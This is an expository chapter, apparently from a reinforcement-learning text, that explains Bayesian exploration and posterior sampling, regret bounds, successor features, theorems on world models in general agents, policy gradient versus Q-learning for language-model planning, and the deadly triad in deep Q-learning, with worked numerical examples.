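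Arumugam and Singh prove that, with H steps in total and rewards between 0 and 1, the resulting policy loses at most 4δ(H − 1)H² compared with the Bayes-optimal one. For ten steps this bound is 3,600δ, so δ can be no larger than 1/3,600 if the loss is to be guaranteed to be at most 1 out of a possible 10. With two candidate environments, about 1,800 representative posteriors are enough for this. The number grows roughly exponentially with the number of candidates, which limits the exact method to small sets. The planner also needs the information horizon as an input, which they concede designers will rarely know.

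*VariBASed* (De Vries, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned approximation of the posterior and approximates the planning by simulating many random futures. On a single GPU, the agent needed less data and less running time than earlier methods of this kind, and it performed better when it planned more.

### Posterior sampling

A much cheaper approach is to plan for one plausible environment at a time. Thompson proposed the idea in 1933 for clinical trials, and it is known as Thompson sampling in bandit problems and as posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) in Markov decision processes. In each episode, the agent does the following:

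1. It draws one complete model of the environment at random from its posterior.
2. It computes the best policy for that model, as if the model were true.
3. It follows this policy until the end of the episode.
4. It updates the posterior with the transitions and rewards it has seen.

With the three slot machines, the agent draws one payout probability per machine and plays the machine with the highest draw. It plays A with probability 0.82, C with probability 0.18 and B almost never. These are the posterior probabilities that each machine is the best, so the agent stops testing a machine once the data have ruled it out.

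Keeping the same model for a whole episode helps when the reward is many steps away, as in the combination lock. If the agent draws a model in which a certain sequence of actions opens the lock, it carries out the entire sequence and finds out whether it works.

Posterior sampling requires solving only one ordinary decision problem per episode, but it doesn't account for whether information will be useful. In the choice between the safe machine and the unknown coin, it tosses the coin with probability 0.45 even on the last play, when the result can't improve any later choice. This lowers the expected reward from that play by about 0.02.

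In the long run this inefficiency matters little. Goo and Hong (2026) proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that the unmodified algorithm's average regret over K episodes is at most on the order of √(SAH³K), ignoring logarithmic factors. In terms of the number of steps T, this is √(H²SAT), which matches the lower bound for Q-learning with a table. Earlier proofs of comparable strength required priors that treat parts of the environment as independent, but this one holds for any prior.

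The proof relies on the fact that, given the data so far, the true environment and the sampled model have the same distribution, so their best achievable values are equal on average. The expected regret of an episode is therefore the expected difference between what the chosen policy would earn in the sampled model and what it earns in the true environment. This difference shrinks as the posterior narrows. The full bound has a second term of order S²AH², which hardly grows with K. For the toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, the main term exceeds this second term after about 50,000 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

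Goo and Hong assume that the agent can sample from the exact posterior and solve each sampled model exactly. They also average regret over environments drawn from the prior. As *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, the agent may still learn slowly in some environments, and later algorithms combine sampling with optimism to cover the worst case.

### Measuring regret in bits

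Lu and colleagues derived a regret bound that applies to any kind of agent, including those that don't keep a full posterior. It requires the designer to name a learning target χ, which is whatever the agent is trying to find out, such as the best action. The target policy π_χ is what the agent would do if it knew the target. The bound is

Regret(T) ≤ √(I(χ; E) · Σₜ Γₜ) + Regret(T | π_χ)

where the sum runs over all T steps. It holds if the agent's uncertainty about the target never increases.

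- **I(χ; E)** is the number of bits about the environment E that the agent must learn to know its target.
- **Γₜ**, the information ratio, is the price of those bits. It equals the square of the expected reward lost at step t, relative to the target policy, divided by the average number of bits gained per step over a chosen period.
- **Regret(T | π_χ)** is the loss that remains even if the agent knows its target from the start.

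For Thompson sampling with 10 actions and rewards between 0 and 1, identifying the best action takes at most log₂ 10, or 3.32, bits, and the information ratio is at most 3.47. The last term is zero because an agent that knows the best action has no regret. Over 10,000 steps, the regret is therefore at most √(3.32 × 3.47 × 10,000), or about 339. If the agent already knew that only two of the actions could be the best, each with equal probability, identifying the best action would take one bit and the bound would fall to 186.

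The choice of epistemic state affects the information ratio, which counts only the bits that the agent retains. An agent that gives up reward to collect useful data gains little if it stores the data in a form that loses most of the information. This makes it possible to quantify the loss from replacing a posterior with a point estimate, or a full covariance matrix with an approximation that takes less computation.

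The bound also explains why an agent may do better with a modest target. With thousands of slot machines, finding the best one takes a long time. An agent that settles for the first machine within ε of the best needs fewer bits, but may lose up to ε per play forever. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) describes the same problem for PSRL. Its example is an environment made of N smaller ones that run at the same time, where the n-th can pay at most 1/n per step. PSRL keeps trying to identify all of them, even those that can pay almost nothing. The paper's agent instead computes a simplified model that loses only a set amount of value, and tries to learn that model.

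### An agent that is rewarded for uncertainty

An agent can also use its posterior to reward itself for exploring. The agent in *EUBRL* (Ma and Lee, 2025) keeps a posterior over transitions and rewards and measures how much the plausible models differ for each action. One of its measures is based on the variance. For the coin at the start of this section, the standard deviation is 0.29 under Beta(1, 1) and 0.05 under Beta(50, 50).

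Earlier methods add a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated reward. Ma and Lee argue that this can mislead the agent, because the estimated reward is itself unreliable when the uncertainty is high. EUBRL uses a weighted average instead:

r′ = (1 − P) · r + P · U

Here r is the estimated reward, U is the epistemic uncertainty, and P is U divided by its largest possible value. Suppose the estimated reward is 0.2 and U is 1/√n after n visits, so its maximum is 1. After four visits, U and P are both 0.5, and the agent plans with a reward of 0.35. Adding U to the estimate as a bonus would have given 0.7. After 100 visits, the agent plans with a reward of 0.19, close to the estimate. Using these modified rewards and the posterior means, the agent builds and solves a single model, acts, updates its posterior and repeats.

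Ma and Lee prove that, for a broad class of priors, the regret of such an agent nearly matches the lower bound for discounted problems that never reset, once the number of steps T reaches the order of S³A/(1 − γ). With S = 10 states, A = 2 actions and γ = 0.9, that is about 20,000 steps.

The tests of EUBRL used several small environments. Chain has five states and very random transitions, while Loop has two deterministic loops, one of which gives twice the reward of the other. The table gives the average reward over 1,000 steps in 500 runs. RMAX assumes the highest possible reward for anything it hasn't tried enough, BEB adds a bonus based on counts, and Mean-MDP plans with the posterior means alone.

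| Agent | Chain | Loop |
|---|---|---|
| EUBRL | 3,473 | 395 |
| BEB | 3,430 | 386 |
| PSRL | 3,158 | 377 |
| RMAX | 3,090 | 394 |
| Mean-MDP | 3,078 | 233 |

Mean-MDP's weak result is the most informative because the agent has a posterior but ignores its spread when planning, so it explores little more than an agent with point estimates would. EUBRL's lead over the best competitors is small. On Chain, another method with a variance-based bonus reached 3,465, within the margin of error.

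The differences were larger in harder environments. In DeepSea, a grid where the main reward is in a far corner and each step towards it carries a small penalty, PSRL got worse relative to the other agents as the grid grew. Ma and Lee suspect that it draws new models too often and keeps exploring when it has almost finished learning. In the random version of DeepSea, EUBRL with a prior that favours exploration solved the task in every run. In LazyChain, the agent starts in the middle of a row with a small reward at the left end and a larger one at the right. Each move carries a penalty of 1, and doing nothing carries no penalty. EUBRL again did best, and it needed less data when all states shared a single set of Dirichlet counts. All of these environments are small enough for tables, and Ma and Lee leave the extension to neural networks for future work.

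### Wrong priors

Bayes' rule can only shift probability among the possibilities the prior includes. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) analyzes how Thompson sampling behaves when the agent considers two models and neither is true. One of its examples is a firm that chooses between two prices.

Suppose the low price really earns 1 per day on average and the high price earns 2, with some noise. Model X predicts 1 for the low price and 0 for the high price, while model Y predicts 0 for the low price and 2 for the high price. Each model's prediction is correct for the price it ranks higher, so the data tend to support whichever model the firm acts on. The firm will eventually settle on one model. If early results happen to favour X, it will charge the low price forever and earn 1 per day less, on average, than it could.

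Suppose instead that X predicts 3 and 2, and Y predicts 1 and 4. X recommends the low price and Y the high price, but sales at each price support the model that recommends the other. In the long run the firm charges each price about half the time and loses 0.5 per day, however much data it collects. In both cases the regret grows in proportion to time. Dai and colleagues also show that the agent does well if one model is closer to the truth at both prices and recommends the better price.

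A prior can do similar damage even when it gives the truth some probability. In an example from *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (2024), safe options succeed half the time, and risky ones succeed with probability either 3/4 or 1/4. The agent's prior gives each risky option a probability of only 1/T² of being good, where T is the number of plays. For 1,000 plays, that is one in a million. Thompson sampling then almost never tries a risky option. If one of them is good, the agent loses an average of 1/4 per play and doesn't collect the data that would correct its prior. Ma and Lee proved that EUBRL can fail in the same way. If its prior is wrong and confident, its measured uncertainty is low from the start, and it can keep choosing the worse of two actions indefinitely.

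Small errors in the prior do limited harm over short periods. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) compares Thompson sampling with a wrong prior and with the right one. If the total variation distance between the priors is ε, the total rewards over H steps differ by at most about H²ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.1 for 10 steps. For 1,000 steps it is 1,000, which is as much as the agent could earn in total, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

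### Approximate posteriors

An agent that can't compute its posterior exactly may explore too much or too little. Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, simulated a choice between two options with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, using a prior that wrongly favoured the worse option. They compared exact Thompson sampling with two distorted versions, which multiplied the posterior's standard deviations by 4.5 and by 0.3. Over 100 steps, both earned less reward than the exact version. The agent with the wide posterior kept trying the worse option, and the agent with the narrow posterior mostly stuck to it.

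More data doesn't necessarily fix this. Phan and colleagues proved that even a small error, if it doesn't shrink, can make regret grow in proportion to time. Whether extra exploration helps depends on how the error is measured. Under some measures, an approximation can count as accurate and still give the wrong option a fixed probability at every step, which extra exploration doesn't fix. Under others, including the one that variational inference minimises, the approximation has to become more certain as the true posterior does. But the agent may never try the better option, in which case the true posterior stays wide. Occasionally choosing an option at random, such as with probability 1/t at step t, prevents this and makes the average regret per step shrink towards zero.

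*Optimal Regret Is Achievable with Bounded Approximate Inference Error* (2022) gives a condition that rules out both failures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, depends on the order in which they are compared. A small divergence in one direction doesn't guarantee low regret. If the divergence stays bounded in both directions, an agent that ranks its options by an optimistic estimate from the approximate posterior can still keep regret growing more slowly than time.

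## Should the agent store a policy, values or a model of its environment?

After training in the corridor, agents that store a policy, action values or a model all step right, but they differ when something changes. Suppose the reward at the left exit rises from 0 to 2. Stepping left is then worth 2 in cell 1, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in cell 2, 1.62 in cell 3 and 1.458 in cell 4. Even in cell 4 this is more than the reward of 1 for stepping right, so the best action is now "left" in all four cells.

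No agent can respond until it takes the left exit or its designer tells it about the new reward. A greedy agent that never explores would keep going right.

An agent that stores only a policy has the instruction "right" for each cell. A reward of 2 at the left exit gives it reason to step left more often in cell 1, but it has no estimates for working out what to do in the other cells.

An agent with a table of action values has to relearn it entry by entry. Suppose it explores by walking left from cell 4 in every episode, with a step size of 0.5. The first episode raises the entry for "left" in cell 1 from 0 to 1, which is more than the 0.729 for "right". The preferred action changes to "left" in cell 2 after the third episode, in cell 3 after the fifth and in cell 4 after the eighth. An agent that mostly follows its table would take longer, because it rarely walks left while the old entries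 for "right" are still higher.

An agent with a model changes one number, the reward at the left exit, and recomputes all eight action values without taking another step. However, it has to plan again after each change, which takes more computation, and any errors in the model carry over into the plan.

### Successor features and general value functions

Successor features separate what an agent expects to happen from how much reward it brings. They require a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, r = w·φ. For a policy π, the successor features of an action are the expected discounted sum of the features after taking that action and then following π:

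ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The action value under π is then w·ψ(s, a), so when the weights change, the agent can compute new values without relearning ψ.

The corridor needs two features, one that equals 1 when the agent leaves by the left exit and one that equals 1 when it leaves by the right. The weights change from (0, 1) to (2, 1). The table compares the true new values with those from successor features for the old policy, "always go right".

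| Cell | True value, left | True value, right | Successor features, left | Successor features, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.62 | 2 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.458 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1.62 | 1.312 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.458 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 |

The new weights correct the choice in cell 1 only. In cell 2, "left" still has a value of 0.656 and "right" has 0.81, because the features describe an agent that takes one step left and then turns around. The agent could recompute its features for the corrected policy, which would fix cell 2, and then repeat this for cells 3 and 4. It could also keep a second set of features for the policy "always go left". If it then gave each action the higher of the values from the two sets, it would choose correctly in every cell.

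Successor features are less useful when the change affects movement. If a wall appears between cells 3 and 4, the features for stepping right from cells 1, 2 and 3 are wrong, and no choice of weights can fix them. An agent with a model only has to change two predictions (for stepping right from cell 3 and left from cell 4) and plan again.

Successor features are a special case of general value functions. Lu and colleagues define a general value function by replacing the reward in a value function with a cumulant, which is any signal the designer wants to predict. The designer can also choose any policy and discount factor. A robot could have one general value function that predicts how far it will travel if it keeps turning left and another that predicts how much battery charge it will use on the way to a door.

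Lu and colleagues argue that an agent with ordinary action values learns only from rewards, although its observations usually contain much more information. They cite a case study of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, which suggested that adding general value functions to DQN could reduce the data required by orders of magnitude. The designers had tailored those functions to the game, and getting an agent to discover useful ones itself is a separate research problem.

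### Why beliefs about the best policy are not enough

An agent needs only its beliefs about the best policy in order to act. But Lu and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps nothing else can't learn efficiently, even if those beliefs are a full probability distribution over policies.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses which of two coins to toss and earns 1 for each toss that lands heads. The best policy is to always toss the coin with the higher probability of heads, so the agent stores only the probability that each coin is the better one. If both stored probabilities are 0.5 and the first coin lands heads, the probability stored for that coin should rise, but as with a point estimate, the stored numbers don't determine by how much. It should rise to 0.667 if each coin's probability of heads had a Beta(1, 1) distribution before the toss, but only to 0.528 if each had a Beta(50, 50)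 distribution.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the problem affects every method that updates a policy step by step and discards past observations, and they suggest it as a reason such methods need so much data. A replay buffer avoids the problem because the agent can go back to the original observations, but the buffer takes more memory and computation.

### Models that only get the values right

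A full model stores more than the agent needs, because most details of an environment don't matter for reward. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment.

The value equivalence principle gives one criterion for what a model can leave out. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and reward functions, if they lead to the same values. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a maze with a single rewarded goal. The best achievable value of a position is γᵈ, where d is its distance from the goal, so a model can confuse two equally distant positions without getting any value wrong.

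MuZero is the best-known agent of this kind. It plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many sequences of moves in its learned model. Lu and colleagues interpret its training as reducing the differences between general value functions computed in the model and those of the real environment. On this view, the model is a convenient way to store a set of general value functions, and it can leave out anything that doesn't affect them.

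A model can save capacity by leaving out details that don't affect value, but this ties it to the rewards used in training. For example, it may treat two positions as the same because they are equally far from the goal. If the designer then moves the goal so that the distances differ, the model gives at least one of the positions the wrong value. An agent that has to handle more goals can therefore safely leave out fewer details.

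### Does broad competence require a model?

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proved that an agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of its environment, meaning that an observer can recover the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's policy. This holds even if the agent has no explicit model and never trained with one.

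The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent observes the state fully and chooses its actions deterministically. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest achievable probability.

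The proof treats the agent's choices as bets. Consider the slippery corridor with exits that lead back inside, and suppose that stepping right from cell 2 reaches cell 3 with probability 0.7. An observer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- Its first action is "left", and its next ten attempts to step right from cell 2 succeed at most k times.
- Its first action is "right", and those ten attempts succeed more than k times.

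The probability of at most 6 successes is 0.35, and the probability of at most 7 is 0.62. A competent agent therefore chooses the second option when k is 6 and the first when k is 7. An observer who tries different values of k and sees where the agent switches can infer that the transition probability is about 7/10.

For a transition with probability P, the error of the observer's estimate is at most

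√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.7, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.07. If the agent is much less reliable, with δ = 0.9, the bound rises to 0.20. Rare transitions can remain almost unknown. For P = 0.001, with the same n and δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.005, about five times the probability itself.

Agents that pursue only immediate goals are an exception. Richens and colleagues constructed an agent that is optimal for one-step goals whatever the value of a given transition probability, so that probability cannot be inferred from its policy.

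They also tested the method on agents that violated the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as agents became able to handle longer goals. The assumptions therefore seem stricter than necessary, at least in small environments.

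Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, which removes a main reason for avoiding explicit models. But their theorem doesn't show that designers should build in a separate model, because an agent trained without one may learn the same information.

### Objections and extensions

One objection is to the requirement that a single failure rate hold for all goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a deterministic agent chooses each action from the current state and the goal alone and isn't optimal, then for any δ below 1 its failure rate exceeds δ on some sufficiently long goal. Small errors can add up, so an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 100 independent sub-goals does only 37% as well as possible on the whole sequence. The result undermines the claim that even a poor agent must have an almost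 perfect model if it can handle long enough goals, but the bound for a fixed goal length still holds.

They instead test one transition at a time, using goals whose best achievable success depends only on that transition. For P = 0.7, n = 100 and δ = 0.01, this guarantees an error of at most 0.007, compared with 0.065 for the original theorem. The method also suits agents that model some parts of their environment well and others badly. However, their certification procedure takes the true probability as an input, so it can check an agent's model of a transition but can't estimate an unknown probability.

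Another objection is that "contains a model" may suggest too much. An enormous lookup table that listed the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem, even if nothing in the agent resembled a simulator. Richens and colleagues accept that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, and that the agent may not use it for planning. Other researchers, though, have found signs of planning inside networks trained without a model. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt on agents that adapt to changes in their environment. It adds that an observer who knows neither the agent's goal nor its model can't recover both from behaviour without further assumptions, because many combinations fit the same behaviour.

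Several extensions relax the other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that randomise their actions, provided δ is below 1/2, and agents that can't observe the full state. It also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the guarantee for every goal with low average regret, and proves that under partial observability an agent must also have something like a belief state. *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* (Goyal and Yadav) deals with partial observability by assuming that the environment resets, so an observer can recreate the same history and test the agent again.

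Letcher and colleagues show how action values can accumulate the same information. Suppose an action may lead to three cells, worth 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for one goal. Ignoring discounting, the action's own value is 0.7. It might always lead to the middle cell, or to each of the outer cells half the time. For a second goal, the cells are worth 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, so the action's value is 0.3 in the first case and 0.75 in the second. The action's values for both goals are therefore enough to distinguish the two cases. In general, identifying random transitions may require as many goals as the environment has states, while one generic goal is enough if the transitions are deterministic.

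P-learning reverses Q-learning by keeping the action values fixed and adjusting a model until the two satisfy the Bellman equation. In a small grid of four rooms, one goal was enough to recover the model almost perfectly when movement was deterministic. It took four goals when wind could push the agent off course and 20 when the agent could teleport. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm, P-learning recovered a model from an agent trained on only four goals, all of which were positions. New policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal even for reaching particular speeds, so the original agent's values contained information that its own behaviour did not show.

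### Policy gradient and Q-learning in language models

Language models trained with reinforcement learning usually learn a policy. In policy-gradient training, the model generates an answer, and the training algorithm makes the tokens in that answer more likely if the answer earns a reward. Q-learning is rare in this setting. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on a simplified planning task.

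The task is to find a path through a network of 100 nodes. The model receives a start and a target and outputs a sequence of nodes. Many planning problems have this form. In Blocksworld, for example, each node is an arrangement of blocks and each link is a legal move. Wang and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer to imitate example paths, then applied reinforcement learning. They tested it on pairs of nodes it had not seen in training.

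From imitation alone, the model learned how often each next node followed a given current node and target in the examples, but it couldn't reliably combine pieces of different paths. Policy gradient with a reward of 1 for a correct path and 0 otherwise is equivalent to imitating the model's own correct answers. It does better than imitating the examples alone because the model keeps finding correct paths that were missing from them.

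The drawback is a loss of diversity. If two next nodes are both correct and each has a probability of 0.5, whichever one the model samples earns a reward and becomes more likely. Since both earn the same reward, nothing pulls the probabilities back towards balance, and they drift until one node dominates. Wang and colleagues proved that the expected distance from an even split never shrinks, even after the model reaches perfect accuracy in training. In their experiments, the model ended up producing a single path for each pair of nodes, and its accuracy on new pairs fell as training continued.

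A common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model, with strength λ. At a stable point, the probability of each next node that remains in use is proportional to

q₀ · exp(p/λ)

where q₀ is its original probability and p is the probability that it is part of a correct path. If two nodes are both certain to lead to a correct path and start at 0.9 and 0.1, they stay there. But if the first is always wrong and the second always right, the right one only reaches 0.23 with λ = 1, compared with 0.94 with λ = 0.2. A strong penalty preserves diversity along with the original model's mistakes.

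In the Q-learning version, the model's scores for each possible next token serve as action values. When the model was rewarded only for a complete correct path, accuracy fell to almost zero. The scores depended only on the current node and the target, so they were the same whether or not the path already contained an illegal step. Without discounting, the scores for almost all next nodes became equal, much as the values in the corridor do when γ = 1.

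Q-learning worked once Wang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty of 1 for each step between unconnected nodes. The score of a next node other than the target then converges to one of three values:

- 1 if the current node links to it and it can reach the target.
- 0 if only one of these is true.
- −1 if neither is true.

All correct next nodes have the same score, so the model keeps its diversity. The scores encode which nodes connect and which targets they can reach, although the model was never trained to predict either directly. Q-learning also worked about as well on paths generated by the original model as on paths generated by the model being trained. This matters because large training systems often generate answers with a slightly outdated or compressed copy of the model.

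With these step-by-step rewards, Q-learning matched policy gradient's accuracy in training and clearly beat it on new pairs. This may be partly because Q-learning's reward also indicated which steps were illegal, while policy gradient's reward indicated only whether the whole path was correct. When individual steps can't be checked, policy gradient can still learn from the final result, but this form of Q-learning failed in that setting.

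## How do network weights generalise, and why does learning in them fail?

A neural network usually has far fewer weights than the environment has states, so each weight affects many states at once. This lets an agent estimate the value of a state it has never seen, but correcting the estimate for one state can make the estimates for others less accurate. The problem is worst for action values, because the same weights also determine their training targets.

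### How one update changes other values

With weights θ in place of a table, Q-learning changes all the weights a little, in the direction that moves Q(s, a) towards its target:

θ ← θ + α · δ · ∇Q(s, a)

Here δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) is the prediction error, the gap between the target and the current estimate. The gradient ∇Q(s, a) lists, for each weight, how fast Q(s, a) changes as that weight increases.

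The new weights also change the value of every other pair, such as action b in state u. If the step is small, that value changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights:

change in Q(u, b) ≈ α · δ · [∇Q(u, b) · ∇Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets, called the neural tangent kernel, is the inner product of the two gradients, found by multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. Changing one value moves the other in the same direction if the kernel is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative. Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019) derived the formula in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* to work out when Q-learning with neural networks is stable.

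A table is the special case where every entry is its own weight. The gradient of an entry is 1 for its own weight and 0 for all others, so the gradients of two different entries have an inner product of 0, and updating one leaves the other unchanged. If a designer merges two entries so that they share a weight, the inner product is 1 and both always change by the same amount.

A network's inner products depend on its architecture and current weights, and they can be large even for two barely related situations. As *Adaptive Q-Aid for Conditional Supervised Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, a single update can then significantly change the value of a state-action pair that isn't in the data.

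### One weight for the whole corridor

Suppose the corridor agent estimates the value of stepping right from cell c as w · c/4, with a single weight w for all four cells. The gradient is c/4, which is 1 in cell 4 and 0.25 in cell 1. The agent starts with w = 0, always steps right and uses α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, as before. When it first succeeds, the prediction error in cell 4 is 1, so w rises to 0.5. The same update raises the value of cell 1 by 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125.

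| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, after the first success | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shared weight, after the first success | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Shared weight, in the long run | 0.333 | 0.667 | 1 | 1.333 |
| True value | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

It took four episodes for any information about the reward to reach cell 1 with the table, and one with the shared weight. But no value of w fits the true values, because the formula always makes cell 4 worth four times as much as cell 1.

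If step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, as we assume for the third row, the weight settles where the updates from the four cells cancel out. Cells 1, 2 and 3 together raise w in proportion to 0.25w, and cell 4 changes it in proportion to 1 − w, so w ends at 4/3. The estimate for cell 4 is then higher than any return possible in the corridor.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that this kind of learning converges with probability 1 if the estimate is a weighted sum of fixed features and the agent updates states as often as its policy visits them. They also showed that for one-step targets the final error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error any weights could achieve. With γ = 0.9, that allows an error ten times as large. In the corridor, the error is much closer to the minimum. The root mean square error is 0.273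 for w = 4/3, compared with 0.259 for the best possible weight, which is about 1.21.

Better features help more than better training here. If the designer adds a second weight that raises all four values equally, the best fit is within 0.005 of the true value in every cell. A neural network has the advantage of learning its own features. Its last layer computes a weighted sum of features, like the corridor formula, and its earlier layers compute those features, which change during training.

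### How a deep Q-network learns

While it plays, the deep Q-network (DQN) keeps training on its replay buffer as follows:

1. It draws a small random batch of transitions from the buffer.
2. For each one, it computes the usual Q-learning target, but with an older copy of the weights, called the target network.
3. It adjusts the current weights to bring its estimates closer to the targets.
4. From time to time, it copies the current weights into the target network.

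Consecutive screen images are very similar, so an agent that trained on them in order would make many nearly identical updates in a row. Drawing from the buffer at random breaks up these runs. The target network keeps the targets fixed between copies, so an update doesn't immediately shift its own target.

Before DQN, combinations of Q-learning and neural networks were notoriously unstable. Mnih and colleagues reported DQN's success on Atari 2600 games in 2013 and 2015. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) describes that success as the breakthrough that showed reinforcement learning could work directly from raw pixels.

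DQN still tends to overestimate values, because the maximum in the target is more likely to come from actions whose estimates are too high by chance. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so the maximum averages 0.5. Double DQN picks the action with the current network and takes its value from the target network. If the two networks' errors were independent, the average in this example would be 0. But the target network is an old copy of the current one, so their errors are related and the correction is only partial.

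### Why values can grow without limit

In a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, learning fails completely although the problem is trivial. There are no rewards, so both states are worth 0. The agent estimates each state's value by multiplying its feature by a single weight w. The features are 1 and 2, so the estimates are w and 2w, and both are exactly right when w = 0.

The first state always leads to the second. When the agent updates the first state, the target is γ · 2w and the prediction error is 2γw − w, so the update is

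w ← w · [1 + α(2γ − 1)]

If γ is above 0.5, every such update moves w further from 0. Hanna's lecture slides give an example with w = 10, γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1. The first update raises w to 10.98, and after 100 updates it is about 115,000. Each update widens the gap between the estimate and its target, because both states share the weight and the target rises almost twice as fast as the estimate.

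Updates of the second state can prevent this. Suppose that each step from the second state ends the episode with probability 0.1 and otherwise leaves the agent there. An update of the second state then lowers w by 0.436αw on average, while an update of the first state raises it by 0.98αw. An agent that follows the process from start to finish updates the first state once per episode and the second state ten times on average, so w falls overall. If the agent instead samples both states equally often, the increases exceed the decreases and w grows without limit.

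The corridor has the same weakness. Suppose the replay buffer contains steps to the right from cells 1, 2 and 3 but none from cell 4. With the shared weight and α = 0.5, each pass through the buffer multiplies w by about 1.13. After 100 passes, w is about 200,000 times its starting value, although the agent has seen no new reward. With a table, the entry for cell 4 would keep its old value and the other three would settle at discounted multiples of it. These values might be wrong, but they would stay finite.

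### The deadly triad and its remedies

These failures arise from combining bootstrapping, off-policy data and function approximation, which researchers call the deadly triad. Bootstrapping makes the target depend on the agent's own estimates. With off-policy data, the agent updates states in different proportions than the policy it is evaluating would visit them. Function approximation lets an update in one state change the values of others.

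Removing any one of them fixes the two-state example. If the agent waits for the actual return, which is 0, each update of the first state multiplies w by 1 − α. If it updates states as often as its policy visits them, w shrinks on average. If it keeps a separate number for each state, the target no longer moves when the first state's estimate changes.

Each of these fixes is expensive. Waiting for full returns usually slows learning down, using only data from the current policy wastes old experience, and a table becomes impossibly large. Most practical methods therefore only weaken an ingredient:

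| Ingredient | Removes it | Weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapping | Full observed returns as targets | Rewards from several steps before the next estimate, or a target network |
| Off-policy data | Training only on data from the current policy | Controlling which experiences the agent samples from the buffer |
| Function approximation | A table | Less generalisation between states, for example from a larger network |

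A target network doesn't stop the growth in the two-state example if the agent updates only the first state. Between copies, w moves towards 2γ times its old value, so with γ = 0.99 and enough training, w almost doubles from one copy to the next. According to St-Arnaud and colleagues, earlier work proved that target networks lead to convergence on a fixed dataset for linear networks with more weights than they need to fit the data, whereas the two-state example has only one weight for two states.

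Achiam and colleagues found a condition that guarantees stability for fixed features. Roughly, for every state-action pair, updates to other pairs must change its value by a total of at most (1 − γ)/(1 + γ) times as much as its own updates do, with each pair's updates weighted by how often it appears in the data. With γ = 0.99, that limit is about 0.5%. Hardly any useful network could meet this condition, since it would barely generalise. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability, so it doesn't explain why deep Q-learning often works without meeting it.

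Achiam and colleagues also describe how the problems reinforce each other. A network that generalises too strongly can raise the values of pairs that are missing from the data. Bootstrapping carries these errors to the pairs that lead to them, and training on those pairs raises the values of the missing ones again. This happens in the corridor when the buffer has no steps from cell 4. They suggest that larger and more varied datasets help mainly by leaving fewer pairs out, while target networks and multi-step returns slow the spread of errors.

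Their own algorithm, PreQN, deals with generalisation directly. It uses the matrix of gradient inner products to adjust the prediction errors in each batch, so that an update for one sampled pair doesn't change the values of the others. PreQN was stable on standard simulated robot tasks without a target network, and it performed close to or better than the best algorithms of the time. However, it takes a lot of computation, and it can't cancel unwanted changes to pairs outside the batch.

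For some processes, theorists can calculate how far the data may differ from the policy. *Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (2025) covers processes that look statistically the same forwards and backwards, such as a random walk along a row of cells. It proves that learning converges if the discount factor is below an explicit limit that depends on how much the process generating the data differs from the one the agent is evaluating.

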